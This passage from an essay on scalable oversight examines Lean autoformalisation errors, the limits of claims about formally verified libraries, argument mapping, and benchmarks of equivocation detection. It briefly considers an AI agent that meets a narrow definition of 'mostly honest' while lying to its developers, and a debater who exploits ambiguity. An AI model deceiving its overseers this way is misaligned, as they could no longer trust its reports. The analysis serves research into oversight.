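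Later cases involve statements that are each legitimate but different. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a proof-search agent that tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. In one of them, problem 741, the result depended on the meaning of "density", which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. Numbers with an even number of digits, for example, make up about 91% of the numbers up to 99, 9% of those up to 999 and 91% of those up to 9,999, so their share never settles and the set has no exact density. Its upper density is the high level that the share keeps returning to, and its lower density is the low one. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the claim for lower density is still open. Anyone who reports that AI "settled problem 741" therefore has to say which density they mean.

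The unit-distance conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved it. A Lean proof in Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, shows that for every constant C, some arbitrarily large sets of n points have more than

n^(1 + C/log log n)

such pairs. This is exactly the negation of Erdős's original wording. A different formal version asks for more than n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. That implies the weaker result, because C/log log n eventually falls below any fixed δ, but the reverse doesn't follow. The package's description says plainly that its theorem is the weaker of the two, so a reader who wants the stronger result knows not to cite it.

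Where a problem in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark allowed several questions, Bloom chose one, usually the hardest. Most of the Lean statements came from an existing public library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. An expert can manage that much review, but the proofs may be so long or strange that mathematicians take months to understand them.

### How often translations go wrong

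People make many of these mistakes. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConsistencyCheck, a test made of 859 pairs of informal problems and Lean statements, which experts labelled as matching or not. Errors of meaning appeared in 16.4% of the human-written statements from miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, and in 38.5% of those from ProofNet, which uses undergraduate textbooks.

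These rates depend on what counts as the same statement. Zhao and colleagues rechecked 300 of the pairs, half of which the experts had labelled as matching, under a stricter rule that lets a translation differ from the original only in ways a reader sees at a glance. Of the 150 pairs labelled as matching, 94 passed. Another 36 translations were equivalent to the original, but showing this took an argument, 12 relied on a reading or assumption that the text didn't state, and 8 weren't equivalent at all. So between 5% and 37% of the translations that experts had approved were bad, depending on the standard used.

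Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical language into Lean, adds another problem. Training a model to write statements that Lean accepts doesn't necessarily make them faithful. Chen and colleagues averaged results over four sets of problems:

| System | Lean accepts the statement | Statement is also faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 73.9% | 33.3% |
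| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 77.3% | 50.1% |
| ReForm-32B | 87.3% | 72.7% |

More than half of the Kimina system's statements that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning, according to a language model used as a judge. ReForm did better by the same measure, partly because it criticises and revises its own translations. Human checkers accepted 86.1% of the statements from the smaller version of ReForm on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the language model's figures.

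All four systems are more than a year old, and newer models are probably much better. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 study in which Claude wrote Lean specifications for programs, and 98.8% of them were arguably valid. On the part of the benchmark that was itself correct, only 81.3% also passed an automatic equivalence test. The gap could come from bad specifications or from the test.

### How to test a translation

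The quickest method is to ask a language model whether the two statements match. The best model that Chen and colleagues tried was right 85.8% of the time. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) accepts a translation only if two models both approve it, which helped catch subtle differences. When prompted to look for particular types of error, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test set, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

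A lenient judge is much more likely to let a wrong translation through when a system can make repeated attempts. Suppose a judge approves 10% of wrong translations, and a system tries eight wrong ones and keeps any that pass. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. *FormaRL* (2025) reports this effect. When the system could sample eight translations, the share of bad ones the check rejected could fall to 52% on miniF2F and 16% on ProofNet.

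In back-translation, a model that hasn't seen the original English statement translates the Lean version into English, and someone compares the result with the original. This catches missing conditions and swapped variables quite well. But a model will naturally translate `between` as "between" and `supply - demand` as "supply minus demand", so the English can match even when the meaning doesn't. To expose such mismatches, the translator has to expand every definition, writing "more than 5 and at most 10" instead of "between 5 and 10", and mention conventions such as subtraction that stops at zero.

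Proving equivalence checks a translation without using English. If an expert has already written a trusted Lean statement R, and a system produces S, the system can try to prove in Lean that R and S imply each other. Allowing any proof makes this test too lenient, because any two provable statements imply each other. "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem are equivalent in this sense, though neither is a translation of the other. Testers therefore allow only short or routine proofs, which makes the test too strict. On 143 theorems from computer science, one such test accepted only 8 translations from Zhao and colleagues' system and 5 from an ordinary AI agent. A major reason was that the test couldn't match types of object that the two statements had declared separately, even when the types were the same in substance.

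Zhao and colleagues' own system, Fyan, splits the original statement and its Lean version into objects, conditions and conclusions, and has a language model pair them up. A condition with no partner shows up as an omission. The model grades each pair, but ordinary code sets the verdict by the worst grade, however good the others are.

The code also tracks the direction of each change. Suppose a premise says "anyone who attends every session and passes the test has a warden's skills". A translation that drops the attendance condition covers more people, so it implies the original. One that adds a condition that the person has worked at the firm for a year covers fewer people, so it doesn't imply the original. A translated premise may be weaker than the original but not stronger, and the reverse holds for conclusions. This is the same entailment check that strengthening fails, applied to translation.

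Fyan doesn't treat a changed statement as the same as the original, even when it implies the original. By default, Fyan sends the changed statement back for repair. A user can accept it instead, but then Fyan has to prove in Lean that it implies a version closer to the source, and the audit has to approve that version too.

Under the stricter labels, 206 of the 300 statements were bad. A model asked directly missed 75 of them, while Fyan missed 46 and wrongly rejected 10 good ones. Zhao and colleagues accept more false alarms because a rejected statement requires only one more attempt, whereas nothing later in the process would catch an accepted error. This tradeoff seems right for an overseer too. But a careful audit still let through more than a fifth of the bad translations.

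### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

The same problem occurs when people translate a theorem back into ordinary language to report it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of widely used open-source software. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they are written for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

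The theorems came from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A test can only try some inputs, but Claude proved that the compiled test programs, run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The summary of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) describes this result accurately, but the headline is much looser.

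| Where | Wording | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | "bounded no-crash properties for 239 fuzz-test entry points across 123 libraries" | The exact bound |
| Anthropic's summary | "security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries" | Which properties, and that they concern the tested entry points |
| Smith's headline | "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries" | That the proof covers only certain properties |

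The most exact of these came out last, and they aren't successive copies of one another. But a reader who starts from the headline could easily conclude that the libraries have no bugs. Suppose a library reads dates from files, and its fuzz test calls only the date-reading function. If that function returns the wrong year without crashing, the theorem still holds. The theorem doesn't cover a 100 MB file, or a second function that the test never calls. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs along the way, so someone with an older copy of a library may not have the code that the theorem is about.

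Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V, and proofs about x86 need a separate model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) notes that x86 is harder to model and presents what the team believes is the first published proof covering an entire x86 Linux program of a common type.

For all inputs within the limit, the proofs still rule out a class of dangerous errors that years of testing had failed to eliminate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people mean many different things by "formally verified". In a safety argument, one judge could accept that a library is verified because there is a theorem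 about its test program, and another could accept that a verified library is safe to install. Even with 180 million lines of correct proof, "verified" would then have changed meaning between the two steps.

### A middle way on paper

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a way to write proofs with some of this discipline but without a formal language. The author numbers every step and states its claim. Each step has its own proof beneath it, which either cites earlier steps by number or breaks down into smaller numbered steps. A reader can stop at any level or keep going until each step is obvious.

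The cycling report might look like this:

1. In the firm's records, cyclists took fewer sick days than drivers. *Proof:* the sickness records.
2. Cycling is associated with fewer sick days at the firm. *Proof:* by 1.
3. If more drivers cycled, the firm would lose fewer days to sickness. *Proof:* by 2.

Anyone who checks step 3 has to look up step 2, which still contains the words "is associated with". The author can't refer vaguely to "the effect established earlier". So this format is good at exposing claims that get strengthened between steps, and a judge only has to read the steps that the proof cites.

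Numbering and citing steps helps less with equivocation. Two numbered steps can both say that Marta is "qualified" but mean different things by it, and the citation will still look correct. The author can also number the definitions and cite them wherever a term appears, but a person or a model still has to check whether each step relies on something the definition doesn't include. Lean would check this automatically. Whether such informal checks are practical for a long argument is a separate question.

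### Arguments that resist formalisation

Even in mathematics, Lean can only express claims about things that somebody has defined. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, according to which two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal. In late 2025, Lean's main library defined the curves but neither quantity. Adding such definitions takes work, much of which AI systems can now do, but each new definition could fail to capture the intended concept.

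Arguments about the world raise a different problem, because they rest on facts and judgements that Lean cannot check. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the firm's sickness records, but not that the days were recorded correctly. It also cannot determine how much weight a study deserves or whether a sample of cyclists is typical. An author can write such judgements as probabilities, and Lean will then check the arithmetic, but the probabilities themselves have to come from outside Lean.

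Formalising only the logic of this kind of argument leaves room for equivocation in the assumptions. Suppose the safety officer writes the argument about Marta in Lean, with "completed" and "qualified" as undefined properties and the signed register and the three steps as assumptions. Lean immediately and correctly accepts the conclusion, because it follows from the assumptions. But somebody still has to decide whether the assumptions are true. If judges each receive one step in English, they can still read the words in different senses, and the Lean proof would only make the result look more certain.

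Real definitions would prevent this, because the officer could not prove that someone with permission to serve has a warden's skills. The officer could still add that claim as an assumption, but a judge who saw it with the definition filled in would know what they were being asked to accept.

Some of the terms that matter most to oversight don't have agreed definitions. The safety case for an AI research agent depended on the claim that the agent is "mostly honest". One could define this in Lean as giving false answers to fewer than 1% of some list of questions, and then prove things about it. But an agent could meet that definition and still lie about what its developers most need to know.

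## What do argument maps and rules of disputation offer?

Teachers and philosophers had ways of checking arguments in ordinary language long before proof assistants existed. Some draw the argument as a diagram and check whether its parts share words. Others follow rules of dialogue that let a participant stop the discussion when a word seems to have changed meaning.

### Two rules about shared words

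An argument map is a diagram with claims in boxes and lines that show which claims support which. The main conclusion usually goes at the top. Premises that support a claim only in combination form a single reason, while independent reasons get separate lines. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder argue that anyone can see the faults in a badly built map, whereas dense prose can give readers a false impression of rigour.

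Students of argument mapping learn two rules for finding premises that an author left out. Twardy (2004), in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, credits both to Neil Thomason. Under the Rabbit Rule, every significant term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise. The name comes from the idea that a magician can't pull a rabbit out of a hat unless somebody put it there first, according to *Rabbit Rule*, a tutorial from Austhink, a company that made mapping software. The other rule, given in Austhink's *Holding Hands* (2006), is that every significant term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

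Suppose a student maps the last step of the safety officer's argument about Marta:

1. Marta is qualified as a fire warden.
2. So Marta can put out a small fire.

The phrase "can put out a small fire" appears in the conclusion but not in the premise, which breaks the Rabbit Rule. "Qualified as a fire warden" appears in the premise and nowhere else, which breaks the Holding Hands Rule. One extra premise repairs both faults:

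1. Marta is qualified as a fire warden.
2. Anyone who is qualified as a fire warden can put out a small fire.
3. So Marta can put out a small fire.

The officer never stated line 2, and a judge who sees it written down may well ask whether it is true. But Austhink's *Using Rabbit* points out that the rule only gives clues to the missing premise, and the student still has to work it out.

Students who map arguments often add premises that are too strong. When Twardy's third-year students mapped arguments about cognitive bias, they would add the premise "People see what they expect". The source text used those words, but taken literally they describe delusion. The author probably meant that people interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of what they already think. So someone who maps an argument can accidentally give it a stronger premise than its author intended.

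The two rules catch some strengthening. In the cycling report, "reduces" appears in the later claim but not in the earlier one, so the Rabbit Rule requires a premise that links association to cause. A dropped qualification is harder to catch. If the premise is that some deposits "may represent early changes" and the conclusion is that they represent early changes, every term in the conclusion already appears in the premise. The Holding Hands Rule would expose the gap only if the student counted "may" as a significant term.

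*Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) has a separate test for this, which compares how certain the premises and the conclusion are. Its example is the argument that Frodo will be late because he will probably drive through downtown. The premise supports only the conclusion that Frodo will probably be late.

### Why an ambiguous word passes

With the extra premise, the argument about Marta satisfies both rules, but it is no better than before. "Qualified" appears in lines 1 and 2, which satisfies the Holding Hands rule even if line 1 is true only when the word means "permitted to serve as a warden" and line 2 only when it means "having a warden's skills". Austhink's *No Danglers* combines the two rules into the single requirement that every significant term appear at least twice. An equivocal word meets this requirement because it must appear at least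 twice to be used in two senses.

Twardy gives an example that goes roughly like this:

1. Nothing beats a juicy steak.
2. Dry bread beats nothing.
3. So dry bread beats a juicy steak.

Twardy shows students such examples once they can apply the rules well, and concludes that mechanical checks can't find equivocation because it is a fault of meaning.

Larger maps can also hide equivocation. "Marta is qualified" is a single box that serves as the conclusion of the reason below it and as a premise of the reason above it. The judges of the two reasons can read it in different senses, but comparing the wording won't reveal this because both reasons share the same sentence.

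### Writing the definition in place of the word

The two rules become much more useful if somebody first replaces the ambiguous word, wherever it appears, with what it has to mean there for the line to be acceptable:

1. The firm's rules allow Marta to serve as a fire warden.
2. Anyone who has a fire warden's skills can put out a small fire.
3. So Marta can put out a small fire.

Now "allow to serve" and "has the skills" each appear only once, so both premises break the Holding Hands Rule. The officer could reconnect them by adding that anyone the rules allow to serve has a warden's skills. But this premise is false, since the firm lets people serve without taking the practical test.

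Traditional logic calls this fault the fallacy of four terms. A syllogism, such as the one about Socrates being a man and therefore mortal, links three terms. The argument about Marta has four, but it uses "qualified" for two of them, so it appears to have three. Matching words can't expose the equivocation, but it can expose the fourth term once each use of "qualified" is replaced with its definition.

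If the officer instead uses a single definition in both lines, the premises hold hands, but one of them fails.

This method depends on good definitions. In the steak argument, someone might replace "nothing" with "no food", which gives "no food beats a juicy steak" and "dry bread beats no food". The premises still appear to match, because "no food" is ambiguous in the same way as "nothing". A better version would be "every other food is at most as good as a juicy steak" and "dry bread is better than going hungry", which clearly no longer link.

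Checking for matching words will also raise false alarms, for example if one person writes "allowed to serve" and another writes "permitted to act". Twardy didn't make students change "human" to "humans" just to make the words match. Definitions also can't replace words inside quotations. If the evidence is a manager's note that "Marta is qualified", rewriting the note changes the evidence, and somebody has to find out what the manager meant.

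Mapping an argument takes time. Twardy estimates that a newcomer needs at least 30 minutes to map a two-paragraph argument with confidence, and Twardy needed over an hour to map a familiar argument by the philosopher David Hume. No judge could map a long report by hand at that rate. A language model could draft the map, but the draft can contain the same mistakes that students make.

### Does mapping improve argument analysis?

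Students who take intensive courses in argument mapping usually improve on reasoning tests, though it is less clear how much of the improvement is due to the maps. Researchers usually report it as an effect size, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Twardy taught argument mapping to a first-year class of about 135 students at the University of Melbourne. The students took one version of the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start of the semester and another at the end, in random order. Their scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, whereas students typically gain about 0.34 over their whole first year. Twardy was new to the method, so the result suggests that it doesn't depend on its inventor's enthusiasm. But the study had no control group, and the courses used for comparison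 differed in many other ways.

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course based on argument mapping. The average effect size was about 0.7, and it was 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses. Earlier reviews had found about 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general and 0.11 for a semester of college without such a course. Van Gelder helped develop the method and knew of no randomised trial of it, and many of the studies were unpublished.

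Other teams have often had weaker results. Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, attributes this to their leaving out essential parts of the method, above all extensive practice. He may well be right, but then the stronger results don't show what maps achieve without that practice.

The best comparison is in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018). At Princeton, 105 students took a seminar in which they mapped difficult philosophical texts, got detailed feedback and spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises. Over the semester, they improved by 2.6 correct answers on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, while a control group of 56 students improved by 0.5 (effect size 0.71). A grader who didn't know which students had taken the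 seminar also rated 15 of their essays higher, on average, than 44 essays by students on a lecture course (effect size 0.87).

Students weren't randomly assigned to the groups, although many of the control students had wanted a place in the seminar. The control students had no comparable training in analysing arguments without maps, so Cullen and colleagues can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of intensive teaching. They also mention other studies in which students who took both tests gained only a third as much on the LSAT as on the California test. The California test's figures of 0.7 and above may therefore exaggerate how much students learn.

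Hoffmann and Catrambone had 95 students write arguments for a given conclusion. Roughly a third used a word processor and the rest used one of two mapping programs. The map users did no better overall, even though only they had taken classes in mapping. This is weak evidence, because the students came from different courses and worked for less than an hour, but it suggests that drawing a map doesn't by itself produce a better argument.

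The same paper shows how often people break a version of the Rabbit Rule. It is hard to say which terms are significant, so Hoffmann and Catrambone divide the conclusion into the smallest parts that can stand as sentences and require at least one premise to address each part. In team projects by students who had learned mapping, 111 of 553 parts (20%) had no premise that addressed them. In the shorter writing task, the figure was 28%.

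None of these studies measured how well people detect equivocation. Some LSAT questions ask for the flaw in an argument, and the flaw is sometimes a word used in two senses, but Cullen and colleagues report only total scores. Hoffmann and Catrambone have eight criteria for a bad argument, and none of them is that a word changes meaning. Hoffmann graded 475 student arguments and felt no need for a further criterion. Equivocation may have been rare in those arguments, or Hoffmann may have recorded it as unclear wording or insufficient support, or missed it.

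### Language faults in real safety cases

Engineers also write long arguments in ordinary language, often as diagrams. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers look for fallacies in three published safety cases:

| What the safety case argues | Fallacies found | Of these, faults of language |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft over Europe can safely fly with less vertical distance between them | 29 | 4 |
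| A clay formation in Switzerland can safely hold radioactive waste | 2 | 0 |
| European airspace can safely operate as a single system | 14 | 6 |

Ten of the 45 fallacies (22%) were faults of language. That category includes ambiguity in general, and Greenwell and colleagues don't report how many were equivocations.

The two trained reviewers didn't always agree on what was ambiguous. In the first case, they read the same nine pages of diagrams and each found two faults of language, with none in common. In the third, one reviewer found six, including the two the other found. Both arguments were drawn as diagrams with claims in boxes, so laying an argument out this way doesn't remove its ambiguities or make them obvious to everyone. A third reader might find ambiguities that both reviewers missed.

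After this review and a survey of five older lists, Greenwell and colleagues drew up a list of 33 fallacies for people who review safety cases. It includes equivocation, inferring cause from correlation, and fallacious composition, which is inferring that a whole system is safe because each part is, without considering how the parts interact. Both reviewers found fallacious composition in the third case, which didn't cover what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another in the next region.

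Two of the omissions matter for AI oversight. Greenwell and colleagues left out fallacies that involve deliberate deception, because they assumed that safety engineers don't intend to deceive. That assumption is reasonable for engineers, but an overseer can't make it about an AI system. They also left out purely logical fallacies, including the fallacy of four terms, because a machine can check the logic of a deductive argument. But a machine can find a fourth term only if the ambiguous word's two senses have separate names or definitions.

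Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people review safety arguments manually and that the work requires expensive expertise. With a list of fallacies, a reviewer knows what to look for but still has to read every part of the argument with every other part in mind.

### "I distinguish"

In a scholastic disputation, one person defended a thesis while another attacked it with syllogisms. The defender answered each premise with "I concede", "I deny" or "I distinguish" (in Latin, *distinguo*). To distinguish was to name two senses of a word, then concede the premise in one sense and deny it in the other. If the second premise used the same word, the defender could make the opposite reply to it. Against the argument about Marta, the replies would be:

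| Premise | If "qualified" means "may serve" | If "qualified" means "has the skills" |
|---|---|---|
| Marta is qualified. | I concede | I deny |
| Anyone who is qualified can put out a small fire. | I deny | I concede |

The defender concedes at most one premise under either sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Denying a premise here only means refusing to accept it without further proof, so the defender needn't show that Marta lacks the skills.

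The defender has to notice the ambiguity, name the senses and say which premise fails in each. In the *Topics*, Aristotle advises the person answering questions to point out an ambiguity immediately, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they noticed it at the time. Someone who notices it only later may still say that they granted the claim in the other sense.

A dishonest debater can abuse that permission, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examining an earlier copy of the debater helps distinguish an honest correction from an evasion.

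A defender can also make pointless distinctions to use up time. We can use the table to identify these, because a distinction matters only if no single sense makes all the premises acceptable. Suppose the conclusion is only that the firm may put Marta on the wardens' rota. A defender who distinguishes the same two senses of "qualified" will have to concede both premises in the first sense, so the argument succeeds.

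### Hamblin's presumption of constant meaning

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin treated equivocation as a problem in the conduct of a dialogue. He studied dialogues through what he called dialectical systems, in which participants take turns to speak and follow agreed rules. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of such a system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues".

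*The Presumptions of Meaning* (Macagno, 2011) explains and develops Hamblin's two-part answer to equivocation. The first part is a presumption that a word keeps the same meaning throughout an argument unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Without this presumption, the participants would have to agree on the meaning of every word before they could discuss anything. Hamblin compared it to the presumption of innocence, so whoever alleges a change of meaning has to give evidence for it.

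Second, such a complaint is a point of order. In a meeting, a member raises a point of order to complain that someone has broken the rules, and the members settle it before returning to their business. Similarly, someone who suspects equivocation can object that "qualified" has changed its meaning without having to argue that Marta lacks a warden's skills. The participants settle that objection before they return to discussing Marta.

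Macagno describes three ways to challenge a speaker's use of a word, and they differ in how much evidence they require. A critic can argue that the word is a technical term or has an earlier definition, or that its ordinary meaning isn't what the speaker assumes. Both of these challenges need supporting reasons. The critic can also show that the word has more than one accepted meaning in the context, which Macagno considers enough to suspend the presumption.

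That last standard seems too low for a hostile debate, because a determined critic can find a second meaning for almost any word. *The Fallacy of Equivocation* (Mac Neil, 1993) sets five conditions for a final verdict against an argument, including that at least two uses of an expression in the argument actually differ in meaning. A low standard for raising the question and a high one for the verdict would probably work best, provided the critic has to give something up to raise the question.

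A speaker can also abuse the presumption by using a word in an unusual sense and relying on listeners to assume the usual one. Macagno's example is from 2011, when the Obama administration told Congress that military operations in Libya didn't need its approval because they weren't "hostilities". Most people would count bombing as hostilities. On Macagno's account, the administration was implicitly using a narrower definition, which required ground troops, sustained fighting and exchanges of fire. Macagno argues that such moves are most dangerous when the listener doesn't know the word could have another meaning.

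The presumption that a word keeps its meaning is reasonable in a conversation because somebody hears both uses and can object. When each judge checks a single step, nobody sees both uses, so nobody can produce the evidence that would overturn the presumption. Hamblin was explicit that the presumption doesn't show that the meaning is constant. Nor can we infer constant meaning from a lack of objections when the judges are isolated.

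Courts have a similar difficulty, since no statute can define all its words. Macagno describes two rules they use. They give words without a special definition their ordinary dictionary meaning, and if a law allows several readings, they adopt the one that most favours the accused. An overseer might do the reverse and read every ambiguous claim against its author, but that would also defeat the honest argument for putting Marta on the rota.

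Mackenzie (1988), in *Distinguo*, turned the scholastic reply into a move in a formal dialogue game. The rules of such games specify which replies a player may make and include a record of what each player has accepted. A player who has accepted that Marta is qualified, and that anyone qualified can put out a small fire, would normally have to accept that Marta can put out a small fire. Mackenzie let the opponent criticise such an argument as equivocal. An earlier system of Mackenzie's separated the ordinary rules of play from an outer set for complaining about breaches, much as a meeting separates its business from points of order.

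The opponent still has to raise the complaint. If there is no penalty for wrongful complaints, an opponent who is losing can complain at every turn, and the players may never get back to the topic. But if a player loses a turn for each wrongful complaint, an honest opponent may stay silent about a shift they suspect but can't yet prove.

### Banning the word

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) describes a way to tell whether two people really disagree or are only using a word differently. They stop using the word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute isn't merely about the word, but if they can't, it probably is.

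In an example from William James, a squirrel clings to a tree trunk and a man walks round the tree to see it, but the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the words "go round", they have nothing left to dispute. They all agree that the man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and that he is never behind it, because its belly always faces him.

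The argument over Libya, by contrast, is a real disagreement. Without the word "hostilities", both sides could agree that American aircraft were dropping bombs and that no ground troops were fighting, but they would still disagree about whether the law required Congress to approve that kind of bombing.

Chalmers's method is meant for disputes between people, but it can also test a single argument. Suppose a judge asks the safety officer to make the case again without "completed" or "qualified". The officer might write that Marta attended every session, that the rules therefore allow her to serve, and that she can therefore put out a small fire. This makes the weak step easy to see. The judge doesn't need to know the two senses of "qualified" in advance, and nobody has to agree on a definition.

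This makes the method promising for words like "honest", which have no agreed definition. A developer who can't use the word has to describe what an AI agent did in tests, and a reader can then ask how those tests relate to sabotage.

Anyone who suspects a word can ask for a ban, and most of the work then falls on the person who has to restate the argument, so bans are easy to abuse. The officer may replace "qualified" with "certified", which is just as ambiguous, so a judge must be able to ban replacements too. But a hostile critic can keep banning replacements until no suitable words are left. Chalmers thinks some concepts, perhaps including the moral "ought", are too basic to restate in simpler terms. Running out of words for such a concept doesn't prove that the parties were only arguing about words.

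Endless requests for definitions cause the same trouble. If an argument has 20 important terms and each definition introduces five more, three rounds of requests require 20 + 100 + 500 = 620 definitions. The critic can write each request in a few seconds, while the author may need several minutes to answer it.

Twardy faced a mild form of this in class. Strict use of the Rabbit Rule filled students' maps with trivial premises such as "a hare is a rabbit". Later in the course, Twardy let students leave these out and took off marks only for a real mistake that the rule would have caught. A debate could treat requests for definitions the same way. The critic would have to name two senses of the word and show which premise fails in each, and would be penalized if neither premise failed. An opponent who has read the whole argument can show this, but a judge who has seen only one step usually can't.

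## How well do people and language models notice a change of meaning?

A rule that lets a debater object when a word changes meaning helps only if somebody notices the change. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often judges notice this when the two uses of the word are in separate parts of an argument. Researchers have measured several related skills, and the results are worse for equivocation than for most other fallacies.

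### Arguing a model out of a right answer

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, introduce LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions. Almost every question comes with misleading arguments for a wrong answer that use each of ten fallacies, including equivocation. Language models wrote the arguments, and another model checked that each contained the intended fallacy. A trial has three stages:

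1. The model answers the question. If it gets the answer wrong, the trial ends.
2. The tester asserts the wrong answer without any argument. If the model accepts it, the trial ends.
3. The tester presents up to three arguments that use the same fallacy, and repeats the question after each one.

The score is the percentage of the remaining trials in which the model still hasn't given the wrong answer after three arguments. "Don't know" counts as resisting. Averaged over four sets of questions, the scores were:

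| Model | Equivocation | Average for the other nine fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29 | 82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87 | 90 |

The three Llama models did worse against equivocation than against any other fallacy. The largest, which has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, was much better at resisting the other fallacies but hardly any better at resisting equivocation. The other three models had more trouble with appeals to authority than with equivocation. All six are far behind current models. Each was scored only on questions it initially answered correctly, so the models' scores don't cover exactly the same questions.

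One question was who would host the 2022 World Cup. Llama 3.1 70B correctly chose Qatar. The tester then argued for Brazil, first claiming that it hosted the tournament "spiritually", through its fans and music. The model replied that the host of a sporting event is the country that organises it and provides the stadiums. After the second argument, the model conceded that Brazil might be the "spiritual host". After the third, which was about a Brazilian broadcaster's streaming rights, it complimented the tester on these "semantic pivots" and changed its answer to Brazil.

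So the model noticed the change of meaning and gave in anyway. The change would have been hard to miss, since the tester openly proposed new definitions of "host" and at one point used the word "equivocation". A debater who wanted to slip a second meaning past a judge wouldn't do that. LoFa therefore measures how well a model keeps its position when challenged, which a judge also needs to do, but it doesn't show whether the model would notice an unannounced change of meaning.

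### Puns and familiar patterns

Most earlier benchmarks give a model a short text and ask which fallacy it contains. One of the broadest, *MAFALDA*, has 200 labelled texts and 23 types of fallacy. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested models on it and six other datasets without training them for the task. They used a score from 0 to 100 that gives every type of fallacy equal weight. GPT-4 scored 49 on *MAFALDA*, or 53 when the researchers led it through the analysis in several rounds, while the best classifier trained on other fallacy datasets scored 36. GPT-4 scored 79 on a dataset of short answers to questions, which has only five types of fallacy.

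Better prompts can greatly improve accuracy. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, had a model first write a counterargument, an explanation and a statement of the text's goal, then turn these into questions about the text. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 18% to 78% on texts about climate change, but only from 40% to 49% on examples from teaching materials. *ForEx* (2026), which has models express their reasoning about climate texts in Lean, points out that a single sentence may lack the context needed to detect a fallacy. This is a minor problem for most fallacy benchmarks but a serious one for equivocation, because a single sentence often contains only one of the word's two uses.

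Short texts that use a word in two senses are often jokes. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collected 502 Reddit posts with deliberate mistakes in logic, and equivocation was one of the three most common types. In one post, a doctor has told a couple that they are going to have a "sun", and the writer asks how to harness its energy when the baby is born. The joke only works if readers notice both meanings. Readers have no joke to alert them when a report calls Marta "qualified" on page 3 and relies on the word in another sense on page 40. In the same study, models that reason at length were good at naming fallacies but often did poorly at deciding whether a sentence contained one, because they overanalysed it and raised many false alarms.

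Fallacy benchmarks may also reward recognizing an argument's form rather than judging whether the argument is good. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) point out that good and bad arguments often have the same form. For example, an argument about the climate that cites a climatologist and one that cites a talk-show host are both appeals to authority, but only the second is a fallacy. The "no fallacy" category of a benchmark should therefore contain plenty of good appeals to authority, but it rarely does. In a sample of 183 items from four benchmarks, annotators found only three good arguments that shared their form with one of the fallacies under study.

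Singh and colleagues had a language model write the missing arguments. A classifier trained on one of the benchmarks wrongly flagged 17% of the benchmark's non-fallacious comments and 59% of the new good arguments. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training for the task, wrongly flagged 24% and 38%. But when the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not for the type of fallacy, Sonnet 5 flagged the new arguments less often than the non-fallacious comments.

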